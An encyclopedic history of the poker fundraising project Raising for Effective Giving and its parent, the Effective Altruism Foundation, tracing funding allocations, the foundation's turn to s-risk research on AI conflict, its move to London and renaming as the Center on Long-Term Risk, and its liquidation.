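# Raising for Effective Giving under the Effective Altruism Foundation, and how it was wound down

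## REG's place within the Effective Altruism Foundation

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) was a fundraising project that asked professional poker players to give a share of their income to cost-effective charities. It began in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas and was run by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. According to EAF's *Standard form publication requirement*, a filing for 2022 under Dutch charity rules, the foundation stopped actively promoting REG in 2021 and from then on kept up only the website and a few activities. EAF has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024.

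### The pledge and the founders

REG came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Its supporters compare and rank charities, which many people find cold. Goldstein (2014), in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, traced REG to this objection. The press had criticised Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher, for ranking charities at all, and he wanted to find people with money who were comfortable with the idea. Through mutual friends he met Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had been asking herself what she and her colleagues contributed to the world. *Effective Altruism*, an introduction to the subject by the German humanist foundation Giordano Bruno Stiftung, makes the same argument that a player who picks bets for their expected value (the average return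 over many hands) can pick charities in the same way.

Players who joined REG pledged at least 2% of their income, or of their winnings according to Goldstein, and wore a patch with the project's initials at tournaments. About 50 professionals joined in the first months. A pledge of this kind brings in money very unevenly. Martin Jacobson wore the patch when he won the $10 million first prize at the 2014 World Series of Poker, and he later gave $250,000 through REG. Boeree told Goldstein in December 2014 that she had had no poker winnings to give since the launch.

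REG recommended charities working on several causes. They included the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets; animal charities such as The Humane League; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The institute is a longtermist charity, meaning that it aims mainly to improve the far future.

Accounts of who founded REG differ. All of them include Boeree, and the fuller ones add the players Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem. The wiki entry *Raising for Effective Giving* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, adds a fourth player, Stefan Huber. Goldstein names only Boeree and Mannino, "along with a few other people". Some lists include EAF among the founders. This simplifies the history, because EAF took over the work more than a year after the launch.

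### Two associations, then a foundation

Two Basel associations, GBS Switzerland (a local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung) and Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), ran REG at first. According to the transparency page of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), EACH obtained tax-deductible status slightly before GBS Switzerland, so some large early donors gave to it, it hired some of the employees, and both associations ended up paying for the same projects. GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and EACH dissolved that December.

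The change of legal form affected who controlled the organization. A Swiss association has members who can vote, whereas a foundation has no members and is run by a board, within the limits of its charter and under state supervision. The federal foundation authority in Bern supervised EAF. REG used the term "members" for players who took its pledge, but the pledge gave them no vote in EAF.

EAF's charter gave it a very broad purpose, to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible. It mentioned poverty reduction, animal suffering, international cooperation and responsible approaches to future technologies. The founder reserved the right to change the purpose. Raising money for malaria nets and researching AI both fell well within it, so the board could move money and people from one to the other without amending the charter.

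### The sister projects

REG was one of the foundation's four main projects. Another, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future and came to concentrate on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example from conflict between advanced AI systems. FRI started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, according to the *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which FRI became in 2020. A third project, Outreach, built up the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries through talks, local groups, conferences and media work.

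Sentience Politics ran campaigns and ballot initiatives for animals, mostly in Switzerland. Both EAF and Sentience Politics' *Transparency* date it to 2014, although the predecessor associations had already booked about a quarter of their 2013 expenses under that name. It was the first of the four projects to leave EAF; FRI's successor followed at the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent British charity. In 2017 EAF split Sentience Politics in two. The Swiss campaigning arm became an independent association, and the international research arm became the Sentience Institute, with a starting grant of $60,000 from EAF. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* says EAF split them because it expected the political work to do better apart from the research. EAF was happy with the result but not with the process, which had involved strenuous talks and long uncertainty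 for both sides. The separation was incomplete at first, since Jonas Vollmer of EAF and Tobias Pulver sat on the new association's board as volunteers, and EAF kept helping with administration, fundraising and legal matters. A smaller project on the suffering of wild animals stayed with EAF until it became independent in early 2019.

EAF thus had a working model for spinning off a project. In *Effective altruism*, Caviola, who co-founded EAF and once directed it, calls the foundation a "project incubator", a phrase that EAF adopted for itself in 2017 in place of "think tank". But EAF kept REG in-house, and in the same reorganisation it divided Outreach into two projects, Community and Philanthropy, and placed REG inside Philanthropy, alongside advice for major donors and regranting. Through regranting, EAF took tax-deductible gifts from donors in countries such as Germany and Switzerland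 and passed them to charities abroad.

### How the board divided the money

The accounts for the early years show how much was spent on each project. The two associations put CHF 47,812 into REG in 2014, or 6% of total spending. In 2015 REG's expenses were CHF 75,166, or 6.7% of the total. These percentages understate REG's size because well over half of each year's total went to grants to other charities. Without the grants, REG's share was about 16% in 2014 and 19% in 2015. FRI was slightly smaller than REG, with expenses of CHF 72,261 in 2015. Nearly all of REG's costs that year went through GBS Switzerland, and the new foundation paid none of them.

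The figures for 2016 are more informative because EAF separated unrestricted gifts from earmarked (or restricted) ones. Unrestricted gifts go to the organisation as a whole, and the board decides how to use them. Earmarked gifts are for a named project. Both kinds paid for EAF's own work, and neither includes what poker players gave to the recommended charities.

| Project, 2016 (CHF) | Unrestricted gifts, divided by the board | Gifts earmarked by donors | Other income | Total |
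|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 | 52,394 | 75,563 | 566,579 |
| Outreach | 279,592 | 50,672 | 49,906 | 380,170 |
| Sentience Politics | 90,630 | 134,687 | 31,560 | 256,877 |
| REG | 69,073 | 134,621 | 31,244 | 234,938 |

The board was free to divide CHF 877,918, and gave half of it to FRI and 8% to REG. Of the money that donors earmarked for a particular project, 36% went to REG and 14% to FRI. REG received almost twice as much from earmarked donations as from the board, while FRI received more than eight times as much from the board as from earmarked donations.

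REG's 8% alone doesn't show what the board thought of the project. EAF explained that the board had considered donors' preferences, the projects' relative effectiveness and their room for more funding (how much extra money they could put to good use). A project that already had CHF 134,621 of its own needed less from the common pot. But differences in earmarked gifts cannot fully explain the allocations. FRI and Outreach received nearly equal earmarked sums, yet the board gave FRI CHF 159,030 more. REG and Sentience Politics were even closer in earmarked gifts, and REG got the smaller allocation. The size of each team and its plans may explain some of this, but the most natural reading is still that the board already ranked research on long-term suffering first in 2016, some years before it reorganised the whole foundation around that research.

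The people who earmarked gifts for REG probably did so for a different reason. A franc spent on a fundraiser can bring in several francs for other charities, which appealed to donors inside the movement as well as to poker players. Dickens (2015), in *More on REG’s Room for More Funding*, recommended REG to small donors and thought it could probably make good use of another $100,000 or so. He had doubts about how much further the poker market could grow, but had some hope for fantasy sports and other new fields. One commenter on his post objected that successful fantasy sports players, unlike poker stars, tend to be private people with little public image to maintain. This debate was about REG's value as a fundraiser and did not cover whether REG served its parent's research aims.

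### Shared staff and the end of earmarking

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) doubled in 2016 from about 12.5 to 25 full-time posts, changed its executive management at the end of that year, and then concluded that it had grown too fast. By the end of 2017 it was down to 18.5 posts, and the remaining projects had begun working more closely together. EAF's plans for 2018 described a shared Berlin office, a shared operations team and staff who discussed overall strategy together. Philanthropy, which included REG, had a provisional budget of CHF 229,664 and three to four posts, compared with CHF 318,188 and five to nine posts for FRI.

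Donors could still earmark gifts at this point, but EAF warned them that money was fungible between its projects. For example, if a board plans to spend CHF 200,000 of general funds on a project and a donor earmarks CHF 50,000 for it, the board can move CHF 50,000 of the general funds elsewhere, and the donor has in effect paid for something else. EAF said that earmarking "may not always make a counterfactual difference", though it frequently would. It also told donors that unearmarked gifts would most likely go to Community, FRI or new ideas, and to Philanthropy only if the funding gap there turned out larger than expected. The wild-animal project was an exception, with a separate budget made up only of earmarked funds. EAF could therefore keep a project's money separate while running the project itself, but it did not do this for REG.

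The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) stopped keeping separate accounts for REG in 2018. Its review of that year's fundraising explained that EAF had become much more integrated, that the staff concerned also had other responsibilities, and that it no longer recorded expenses by project. EAF therefore estimated REG's 2018 costs. Using figures from earlier years and staff members' recollection of their hours, it put the combined cost of REG and regranting at $171,263, then split this using a formula based on the number and volume of donations, which assigned $68,505 to REG. FRI's finances were merged into the same general account, "EAF core", that year. After that, outsiders could no longer make the comparison that the 2016 figures allow.

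Late in 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation announced in its plans for 2019 that donors could no longer earmark gifts for projects such as REG or FRI, with possible exceptions for large donations. The rule covered only EAF's own work, so poker players could still choose which outside charities to support. But it ended the usual way of funding REG's staff in particular, which had provided 57% of the project's income in 2016. The exception could help rich supporters but not the small donors whom Dickens had addressed.

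### Who was in charge

In November 2015 Ruairi Donnelly was REG's executive director, and a commenter on Dickens's post said it had four paid staff. By 2018 REG no longer had its own team. Stefan Torges, who reported on that year's fundraising, became co-executive director of EAF that year alongside Vollmer. He thanked Alfredo Parra, Kim Korte and Thomas Moispointner for helping with the fundraising projects. Parra was also EAF's officer for equal opportunity and organisational health. EAF estimated that REG and regranting together took up the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff.

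Mannino was president of the board until he resigned, for reasons that the Effective Altruism Foundation said included strategic differences. The Dutch filing for 2022 lists Donnelly first among the board members, followed by David Althaus, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and Parra. A later board consisted of Althaus as president, Parra as vice-president and Sidhu-Brar. Althaus and Sidhu-Brar were still in office when the liquidation began. Donnelly and Parra, who had both worked on REG, sat on the board responsible for it after active promotion had stopped, so unfamiliarity with the project is unlikely to explain why the board let it go.

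The difficulty arose because REG was part of EAF rather than a separate charity. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* explains that board members served unpaid, but that the charter allowed EAF to employ them in other roles. EAF's conflict-of-interest policy dealt with conflicts between a member's duty to EAF and a private interest or a duty to another body, such as another charity. Choosing between REG and FRI did not create such a conflict, because both belonged to EAF. If REG had been a separate charity, its trustees would have had to consider what was best for REG's purpose, but EAF's board had to consider EAF's purpose, which by 2018 EAF understood mainly as reducing s-risks.

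The arrangement gave REG an office, an operations team, tax-exempt status in several countries and staff who could process thousands of donations, none of which a group of four could easily have built. But REG competed with EAF's own priorities for staff time. In 2018 EAF spent considerably less time on REG, mostly stopped looking for new donors and looked after its most important existing contacts. It listed changing strategy too slowly among its mistakes that year, because its fundraising approach was poorly suited to financing the individual scholars and little-known research groups that it now most wanted to support. EAF concluded that it had allocated staff time badly, though a donor who cared mainly about malaria nets had little reason to agree.

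## The foundation's turn to s-risk research and its move to London

At the end of 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation still described itself as a Berlin-based "meta-charity", a charity that mainly helps other charities. By the end of 2019 its stated mission was to build a global community of researchers and professionals working to reduce s-risks, and it described its projects on poverty and animals as past work.

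### Why EAF narrowed its work

EAF narrowed its work because it considered s-risk research more pressing than its other activities, a judgement that rests on premises many donors to malaria charities would not share. The older projects had not failed. In 2019 a ballot initiative that EAF had launched in Zurich led the city to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year and to allocate the money according to research on effectiveness.

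In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) listed the conditions under which a donor should support it. Donors should want to prioritise the long-term future. They should also give considerable weight to an ethics focused on suffering, or think s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures, or think work on s-risks is neglected and reasonably tractable. They should also trust EAF's strategy, which meant, for example, believing there was at least a 5–10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. EAF advised anyone who disagreed to give elsewhere. A year earlier, it had called the neglect of this work a stronger reason for support than pessimism about the future, so a donor could accept the case while expecting the future to go well on the whole.

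EAF's standing among other longtermists also influenced the change. Until 2018, the people working on s-risks collaborated little with the larger group working on existential risks, such as human extinction. EAF asked that group for feedback over several years and responded by moving away from public moral advocacy and towards research.

There was little evidence that this research was useful. When a commenter on the 2019 plans asked for some, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) pointed to the good reception of a talk on s-risks by its researcher Max Daniel and to citations by the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Both show that other researchers were paying attention to the work, but not that it had reduced a risk. EAF also reported criticism that its research was often too long and too broad.

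The change took several years. The board favoured FRI when it divided its unrestricted funds in 2016, and the vision EAF adopted in 2017 singled out s-risks. Yet EAF later admitted that it was still substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of 2018.

### How conflict between AI systems could cause suffering

The clearest account of EAF's concerns at this point is the research agenda it began to publish in December 2019. Its author, Jesse Clifton, was a doctoral student in statistics who had joined the research team part-time that year. The agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), deals with AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wanted to prevent "cooperation failures", in which powerful actors using such AI end up with an outcome that is worse for all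 of them than one they could have agreed on. Examples include wars and threats that are carried out.

Threats matter here because they can give an AI system that is merely indifferent to others a reason to make them suffer. Suppose two AI systems are bargaining over resources, and one of them has the goal of protecting conscious beings. The other threatens to create a vast number of conscious digital minds and make them suffer unless it gets what it wants. Carrying out the threat would use up computing power, so the first system might doubt it. To make the threat credible, the second system commits in advance to going through with it. Meanwhile, the first has committed never to give in, hoping to discourage threats. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the minds suffer, although neither system wanted that. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's co-director, confirmed in the comments on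 the 2020 plans that the s-risks EAF had in mind mostly involved artificial minds of this kind.

Clifton compares such commitments to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. In his version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10. Each driver would like to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, because the other then does best to swerve. If both do this at once, they crash. Even without commitments, the game with these payoffs has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

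Greater openness between the parties could help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But openness also makes commitments more tempting, since a driver gains from throwing away a steering wheel only if someone can see it happen. Clifton left open which effect is stronger and when.

Clifton was more definite about what a peaceful settlement could look like. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and one has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one. If they instead let a trusted simulator draw the winner with the same odds, the expected values rise to 60 and 40 because both avoid the cost of the war. But the two sides must agree on the odds and believe that the loser will hand over the territory. Clifton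 therefore considered private information and the lack of credible promises the most plausible causes of conflict between rational agents.

Another proposal in the agenda, "surrogate goals", aims to make threats harmless. The designers of an AI system would give it an additional goal that nobody cares about, and make it respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against its real ones. A threatener would then have reason to target the surrogate, and nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities in 2026, particularly its work on changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off. The centre's other main research programme now studies the personas of language models, which Clifton's agenda did not single out.

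The agenda drew on game theory, machine learning, international relations and the philosophy of decision-making. EAF's experience running local groups, ballot campaigns and poker fundraising was of little use for this work, which needed different staff.

### From the plans for 2019 to the workshops

Late in 2018, EAF published plans for 2019 based on its new priorities. It would hand most of its community building in German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), to a network that supported local groups, and to the groups themselves. It would keep raising several million dollars a year for other charities, without prioritizing growth in this area. EAF budgeted $925,000 for an expected 12 full-time-equivalent staff.

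EAF also acknowledged that it could not offer researchers the kind of environment found at universities, AI companies and some other organisations, so it wanted to act as a hub for people working elsewhere. The EAF Fund, which it had launched in 2018 with two initial grants, would pay students, academics, independent researchers and organisations to work on its topics. EAF would also advise them on their careers and handle administration for some of them.

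Three workshops in 2019 served the same purpose. The first brought together junior researchers in Berlin for two days in March. In May, 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy met near San Francisco, including some from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. They rated the content at 4.3 out of 5 and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings reflect how useful the meeting seemed at the time to people who had chosen to attend. The third workshop, held near London in November, included both junior and more experienced people. EAF credited the workshops with improving its priorities and research agenda.

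The fund's first application round led to six grants worth $221,306, but another $600,000 remained unspent, partly because EAF had failed to hire a grants analyst. In 2019, a lack of people who could judge and lead research constrained the new strategy more than a lack of money did.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and the communication guidelines

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research and general operations. Spread evenly, the grant would cover about half of EAF's 2020 budget, although EAF could also use some of it for grants to others. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it had "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, because it thought that speculative research focused on suffering could do harm unless people communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees to emphasise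 goals that people with different values share.

EAF had been writing rules for such communication since March. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) feared that a reader who came to see the future as bad overall, and who disregarded ordinary morality, might try to bring about human extinction. They asked writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks and to include some of the best arguments against their own views. Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff members who investigated the grant, wrote a matching document for other longtermists, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, which asked them to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives.

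A commenter on EAF's 2020 plans thought this arrangement was uneven. The commenter argued that people who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to care about terrible futures, so they give up little by mentioning them, whereas authors focused on suffering had to weaken the case for their own ethics. Vollmer replied that both documents called for moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's concerns, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people within effective altruism. The commenter still thought the two sides treated each other differently, but conceded that the arrangement might be fair.

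Knutsson (2019), a former FRI researcher, made a more serious charge. He had gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, and he thought the arrangement suppressed philosophical views. That November he sent written questions about this to Stefan Torges, EAF's other co-director, who declined to answer them. In its own review, EAF said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. That makes some link very likely, but it does not establish that the guidelines were a condition of the grant. EAF conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

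### From Berlin to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was based in Basel in its early years. By the end of 2017 it ran its work from Berlin, where it moved in with a large German foundation, Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, in 2018. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London. Its legal seat stayed in Basel throughout.

EAF said it was moving because it expected to attract and keep staff more easily in London, and because it wanted to work with researchers and effective altruism organisations there and in Oxford. The move also fit EAF's conclusions from an internal study of successful research groups, which were that its researchers should work closer together and that it needed stronger research leadership. A team of six was to work from the new offices, and EAF expected some of its remote researchers to join them during 2020.

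The move was expensive. EAF lost its free office space, and living in London cost far more than living in Berlin. The plans for the three years around the move show how the budget changed:

| Year | Budget | Expected full-time equivalents | Budget per full-time equivalent | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHF 953,679 | 14–19 | CHF 50,000–68,000 | CHF 882,065 (11 months) |
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | $77,000 | $1,400,000 (18 months) |
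| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | $134,000 | $1,305,000 (15 months) |

The budget per full-time equivalent rose by 74% between the plans for 2019 and 2020. The move to London may not explain all of this increase, because the charity's fixed costs were also spread over fewer staff. But *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, confirms that the budget rose substantially after the move, mainly because the higher cost of living pushed up salaries.

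By then the team had grown to about fourteen full-time equivalents. This fits EAF's expectation that London would make hiring easier, but the centre had also received about $1.24 million from a new funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and warned that it might struggle to maintain its operations without that support.

Some people in EAF's network opposed the move and had the impression that EAF had not thought it through. EAF accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had sometimes announced the decision without much care, and then spent time explaining its reasons.

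### Mistakes during the change

EAF admitted in its review of 2019 that when it decided to concentrate on s-risk research, it had not sufficiently understood how this would change the daily work and responsibilities of all its staff. It thought it could have foreseen more of this and made the transition easier. EAF also had no reliable routine for annual planning, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations.

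EAF's quick change of course led to several other mistakes. In August 2019 it realised that it had not done enough to ensure a smooth handover of national community work in Germany, and it put extra resources into fixing this. It had also made offers for two analyst posts, but one candidate declined and the other appointment did not work out within the first few months. EAF later thought it should have understood the roles better before hiring. Its researchers circulated nine internal papers among workshop participants but fell seriously short of their goals for finished written work, even though EAF had just made research its main purpose.

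EAF tried to address these problems in its plans for 2020. It wanted to hire more researchers, continue the workshops and run at least one open round of grants. It hoped that Clifton would become lead researcher in the middle of the year, since nobody on the research team combined academic experience with management skills. It planned to continue fundraising from poker players but not to expand it.

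### The new name

On 6 March 2020 EAF renamed the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and announced that it would stop using its own name as a brand. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name confusing and grandiose for such a small group. British law protects the word "institute", and the word also suggested that the group mainly produced academic publications, when it also made grants, held workshops and gave career advice.

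EAF dropped the name "Effective Altruism Foundation" for different reasons. It had chosen the name to suit its work coordinating the movement in German-speaking countries, which it had since given up. People in Britain could also easily confuse the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The team considered more than 600 ideas for the new name. It left out the word "suffering" because academics and others outside the movement tended to associate it with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. Instead, the team stated the aim of reducing suffering in the tagline and mission statement.

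EAF remained the name of the legal entities after the renaming, which did not create a new charity. CLR was one of EAF's projects until it became independent at the end of 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk records that EAF also paid out every grant the research fund made until then. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the notice, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), adds that CLR would carry out "most of our activities". Poker fundraising was among the activities that stayed outside CLR.

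## How REG was wound down and the foundation closed

REG still raised money from poker players after the March 2020 renaming, though with less staff time than before 2018. EAF seems never to have announced a closure, and it let the project shrink in steps until 2021.

### From less effort to no promotion

EAF mostly stopped looking for new poker players in 2018, but it did look for donors elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) reported spending about 100 hours on fundraising tests in the blockchain community and another 100 or so among actual and would-be philanthropists in Germany, and decided not to pursue either. Promising first conversations with major philanthropists also mostly came to nothing, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018). EAF thought it should have agreed on regular check-ins with them, and talked less about effective altruism and more about the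 problems they wanted to solve.

In spring 2019, a few months after making growth a low priority, EAF said it would keep its fundraising for other charities at its current level. By the end of the year it had dropped its plans to advise wealthy individuals on their giving, and it again planned to keep REG the same size in 2020. By December 2020 Jonas Vollmer, formerly one of EAF's two directors, was running EA Funds, a grantmaking service within the effective altruism movement. The other, Stefan Torges, went on to manage operations and community building at CLR.

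EAF stopped promoting REG in 2021 but did not disclose this in its official filings until the one for 2022, which explained that it had withdrawn "active resources" from promotion the year before to focus on CLR. Its filing for 2021 had listed REG as a continuing programme and mentioned no reduction. The EA Forum's wiki entry, last edited in January 2022, also still described REG as a working charity. The 2022 filing is the last known official statement about the project. EAF kept the website and "certain activities" going, but it is unclear what those activities were or how long any of this lasted.

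### Why EAF let REG go

In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) explained that it was not expanding REG because raising money for others did not directly contribute to its main priorities and because REG was difficult to scale further. Another reason was EAF's earlier complaint that its fundraising did not suit the scholars and little-known groups it now wanted to support.

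The mismatch with little-known researchers is the most convincing of these reasons. A poker player can compare malaria charities by the cost and results of their bed nets, but has to rely much more on EAF's judgement when paying for a doctoral student's work on bargaining between AI systems. EAF also didn't urgently need more money for such grants, since its research fund already held more than it had managed to give away.

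The difficulty of scaling REG was a weak reason to stop promoting it, though a good reason not to expand it. Even with $150,000 added for what its staff could have earned and donated in well-paid jobs elsewhere, EAF's estimate of REG's cost in 2018 was less than $220,000, while REG raised several million dollars. This does not prove that REG could have kept up these results, because EAF attributed them mainly to fundraising in earlier years. If staff had only looked after existing donors, income would probably have fallen as players left the game or lost interest.

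It is harder to judge whether REG served EAF's priorities. About 34% of the money EAF credited to REG in 2018, or roughly $1.75 million, went to longtermist charities. That was nearly twice EAF's budget for 2019. When EAF made fundraising a low priority in December 2018, it had expected to raise over $4 million for other charities that year, with around 15%, or some $600,000, going to long-term causes. EAF knew the higher figure by the time it published its plans for 2020 and still chose not to expand REG.

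However, not all longtermist charities work on s-risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, studied AI dangers in general. So the $1.75 million is best treated as an upper limit on what REG's donors gave towards EAF's own aim in 2018, and the true amount could be far smaller.

A commenter on EAF's plans for 2019 called REG and the Zurich ballot initiative "unique, hard-to-replace work", and asked what distinguished EAF's research from that of other groups concerned with the long-term future. EAF answered that its research differed in its philosophical focus, which in practice meant studying conflict involving AI systems. The commenter was right that REG would be hard to replace, because few organisations could have matched its standing among poker players. But EAF could agree and still think that its staff would do more good by researching s-risks.

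EAF's reasons justify moving its own staff to research, but they don't explain why it didn't find somebody else to run REG. It had already turned several projects into independent organisations. In its plans for 2020, EAF said it was looking for a successor for its regranting service, but it didn't mention looking for one for REG. One possible explanation is that REG depended on personal ties between players and a few staff members, which are harder to hand over than a system for processing donations.

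### The end of regranting and the fall in donations

EAF handed over regranting far more carefully. In 2018 it came into contact with the team behind Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that Sebastian Schwiecker launched in April 2019. In mid-2019 the two sides decided that only one of them should run the service. EAF announced the handover in *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service* (2020), which it updated in November 2021. Since 2014, EAF had processed more than 28,000 donations from over 6,000 donors, worth over €19 million.

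EAF stopped accepting gifts for other charities from German donors on 31 December 2020 and from Swiss donors a year later. It cancelled monthly payments where it could, and asked people who paid by bank transfer to cancel their standing orders. Any money that arrived after these dates would go to CLR, which researches AI conflict, even if the donor had set up the payment for another cause, such as malaria nets.

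Effektiv Spenden set up a Swiss charity in 2021 with EAF's support. Donors in Switzerland provided 48% of its donations that year (Effektiv Spenden, 2022). EAF named no successor for Dutch donors in its notice.

EAF's own income from donations fell steeply over the same period. The table gives figures from its filings under the Dutch charity rules, in euros, the currency printed on the form:

| Year | Donations received | Grants received | Grants and donations paid out |
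|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,495,599 | 1,767,431 | 6,675,608 |
| 2021 | 3,472,099 | 1,666,190 | 3,344,252 |
| 2022 | 363,124 | 2,603,081 | 1,623,606 |

Donations fell by 47% in 2021 and by another 90% in 2022. These figures include private gifts and possibly similar income, such as legacies, but not grants from other charities. Payments to other organisations and individuals also fell sharply, as one would expect if EAF had simply passed on much of the donated money.

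The end of regranting is probably the main cause, especially in 2022, the first year EAF no longer took gifts for regranting from Swiss donors. The fall in 2021 is harder to explain. The filings cover only the Swiss foundation, and German donors may have given partly through its German affiliate. REG's decline may have contributed in both years, and from 2021 some supporters may have given directly to the new British charity. EAF did not report these effects separately, so the totals do not measure how much REG's own income fell.

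### The move to a British charity

According to Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, CLR registered as a charity in England and Wales on 7 July 2021, with "Effective Altruism Foundation" among its other names. CLR's first charitable object is to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI. Its objects also let it advance any other charitable purpose, particularly by making grants, so they alone would probably not have prevented it from taking on REG.

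The Center on Long-Term Risk dates the move of its operations to the end of 2021. However, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote in its filing for that year that it had transferred part of its British research in December, "but not all", and would continue research of its own.

Later events fit EAF's description better. The Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) records that EAF gave the new charity office improvements, furniture and computers worth £48,611 on 31 December 2021, but dates the transfer of operations to 2021–22. EAF still had nine full-time-equivalent staff in 2022, down from 16 the year before, and mentored six junior researchers of its own that summer. By then, supporting the British charity had become EAF's largest programme, according to the foundation's transparency page.

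Grantmaking moved from EAF to CLR more slowly. Up to the end of 2022, CLR's fund made no grants through the British charity, while EAF made nine on the fund's recommendation, worth $304,350. In 2023 EAF made four more for £63,900 and CLR made three for £31,533, according to the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). In 2024 EAF made four grants totalling £9,724 and CLR made three totalling £128,874.

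Three of the four board members EAF named in its filing for 2021 also served as trustees of the British charity: Ruairi Donnelly, Linh Chi Nguyen and Max Daniel. Donnelly, once REG's executive director, chaired the charity until July 2023.

### Liquidation

After the transfer, EAF mainly collected donations for the Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) and made a few grants on CLR's advice. In 2024 EAF "opted to cease operations" and began liquidation, according to CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024). It passed both restricted and unrestricted donations to CLR for the charity's work.

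An organisation in liquidation settles its debts and distributes what is left, and it need not be insolvent to do so. The wording in CLR's accounts suggests that EAF chose to close. EAF ended 2022 with assets of about €1.1 million and a surplus of €48,762 for the year. It posted no later accounts on its transparency page, so its financial position when it closed is less clear.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) formally entered liquidation on 16 December 2024. In its notice, it thanked its supporters and named Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator, but gave no reason for closing. Kestenholz had been one of CLR's first trustees, from July to September 2021. CLR says EAF's operations ended in 2025, which is consistent with a liquidation that began so late in 2024. On its front page, EAF now describes itself in the past tense and encourages readers to support CLR, which EAF says carries forward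 a similar mission. The page does not mention REG.

### What outlasted REG

CLR remains active. It had an average of 17 staff in 2024 and spent £2.36 million, slightly more than its income of £2.31 million. In October 2026 it listed its funders as individual donors and institutions including Macroscopic Ventures (a Swiss non-profit called Polaris Ventures until early 2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland.

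Grants provided more than 99% of CLR's donated income in 2023 and 92% in 2024, although some of that money may have started as individual gifts to EAF or its affiliates. CLR could have used more money, since a funding shortfall forced it to plan a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022. But poker players had mostly given to other charities through REG, and it is unclear how many would have funded s-risk research.

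In poker, REG's closest counterpart was the Double Up Drive, a yearly campaign led by the professional player Dan Smith in which large donors match other people's gifts. EAF helped run it in December 2018 and said the matching donors had learned about effective altruism through REG. But Smith could also raise money through his own contacts. He collected $1.7 million from 134 people in an earlier year-end drive that he promoted on social media, according to Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive*. More than $1 million came from the brothers Tom and Martin Crowley, who played daily fantasy sports, one of the fields in which Dickens had hoped REG could grow.

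In an undated article, PokerGO News recommended both the Double Up Drive and REG, and reported that over 300 players had pledged 2% of their yearly profit to REG. Smith's campaign did not need EAF to survive, but it is unclear whether it still runs in 2026.

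## How much money REG raised

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported in its *Standard form publication requirement General ANBI* for 2021 that REG had raised over $14 million since 2014 and advised more than 500 donors. It did not explain there how it had counted the money. Elsewhere, EAF used two measures, which differ by more than $2 million for 2018. Registered donations are all the gifts that EAF recorded in connection with a fundraising project, whatever caused them. Counterfactual donations are the part that EAF estimated people would not have given without its work.

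### The figures by year

REG at first published quarterly reports on the money it moved, then half-yearly reports in 2016. Dickens added up the first four quarterly reports in *My Cause Selection* (2015) while deciding where to donate. The table combines his sums with EAF's later figures. It leaves out regranting, and a dash marks a missing figure.

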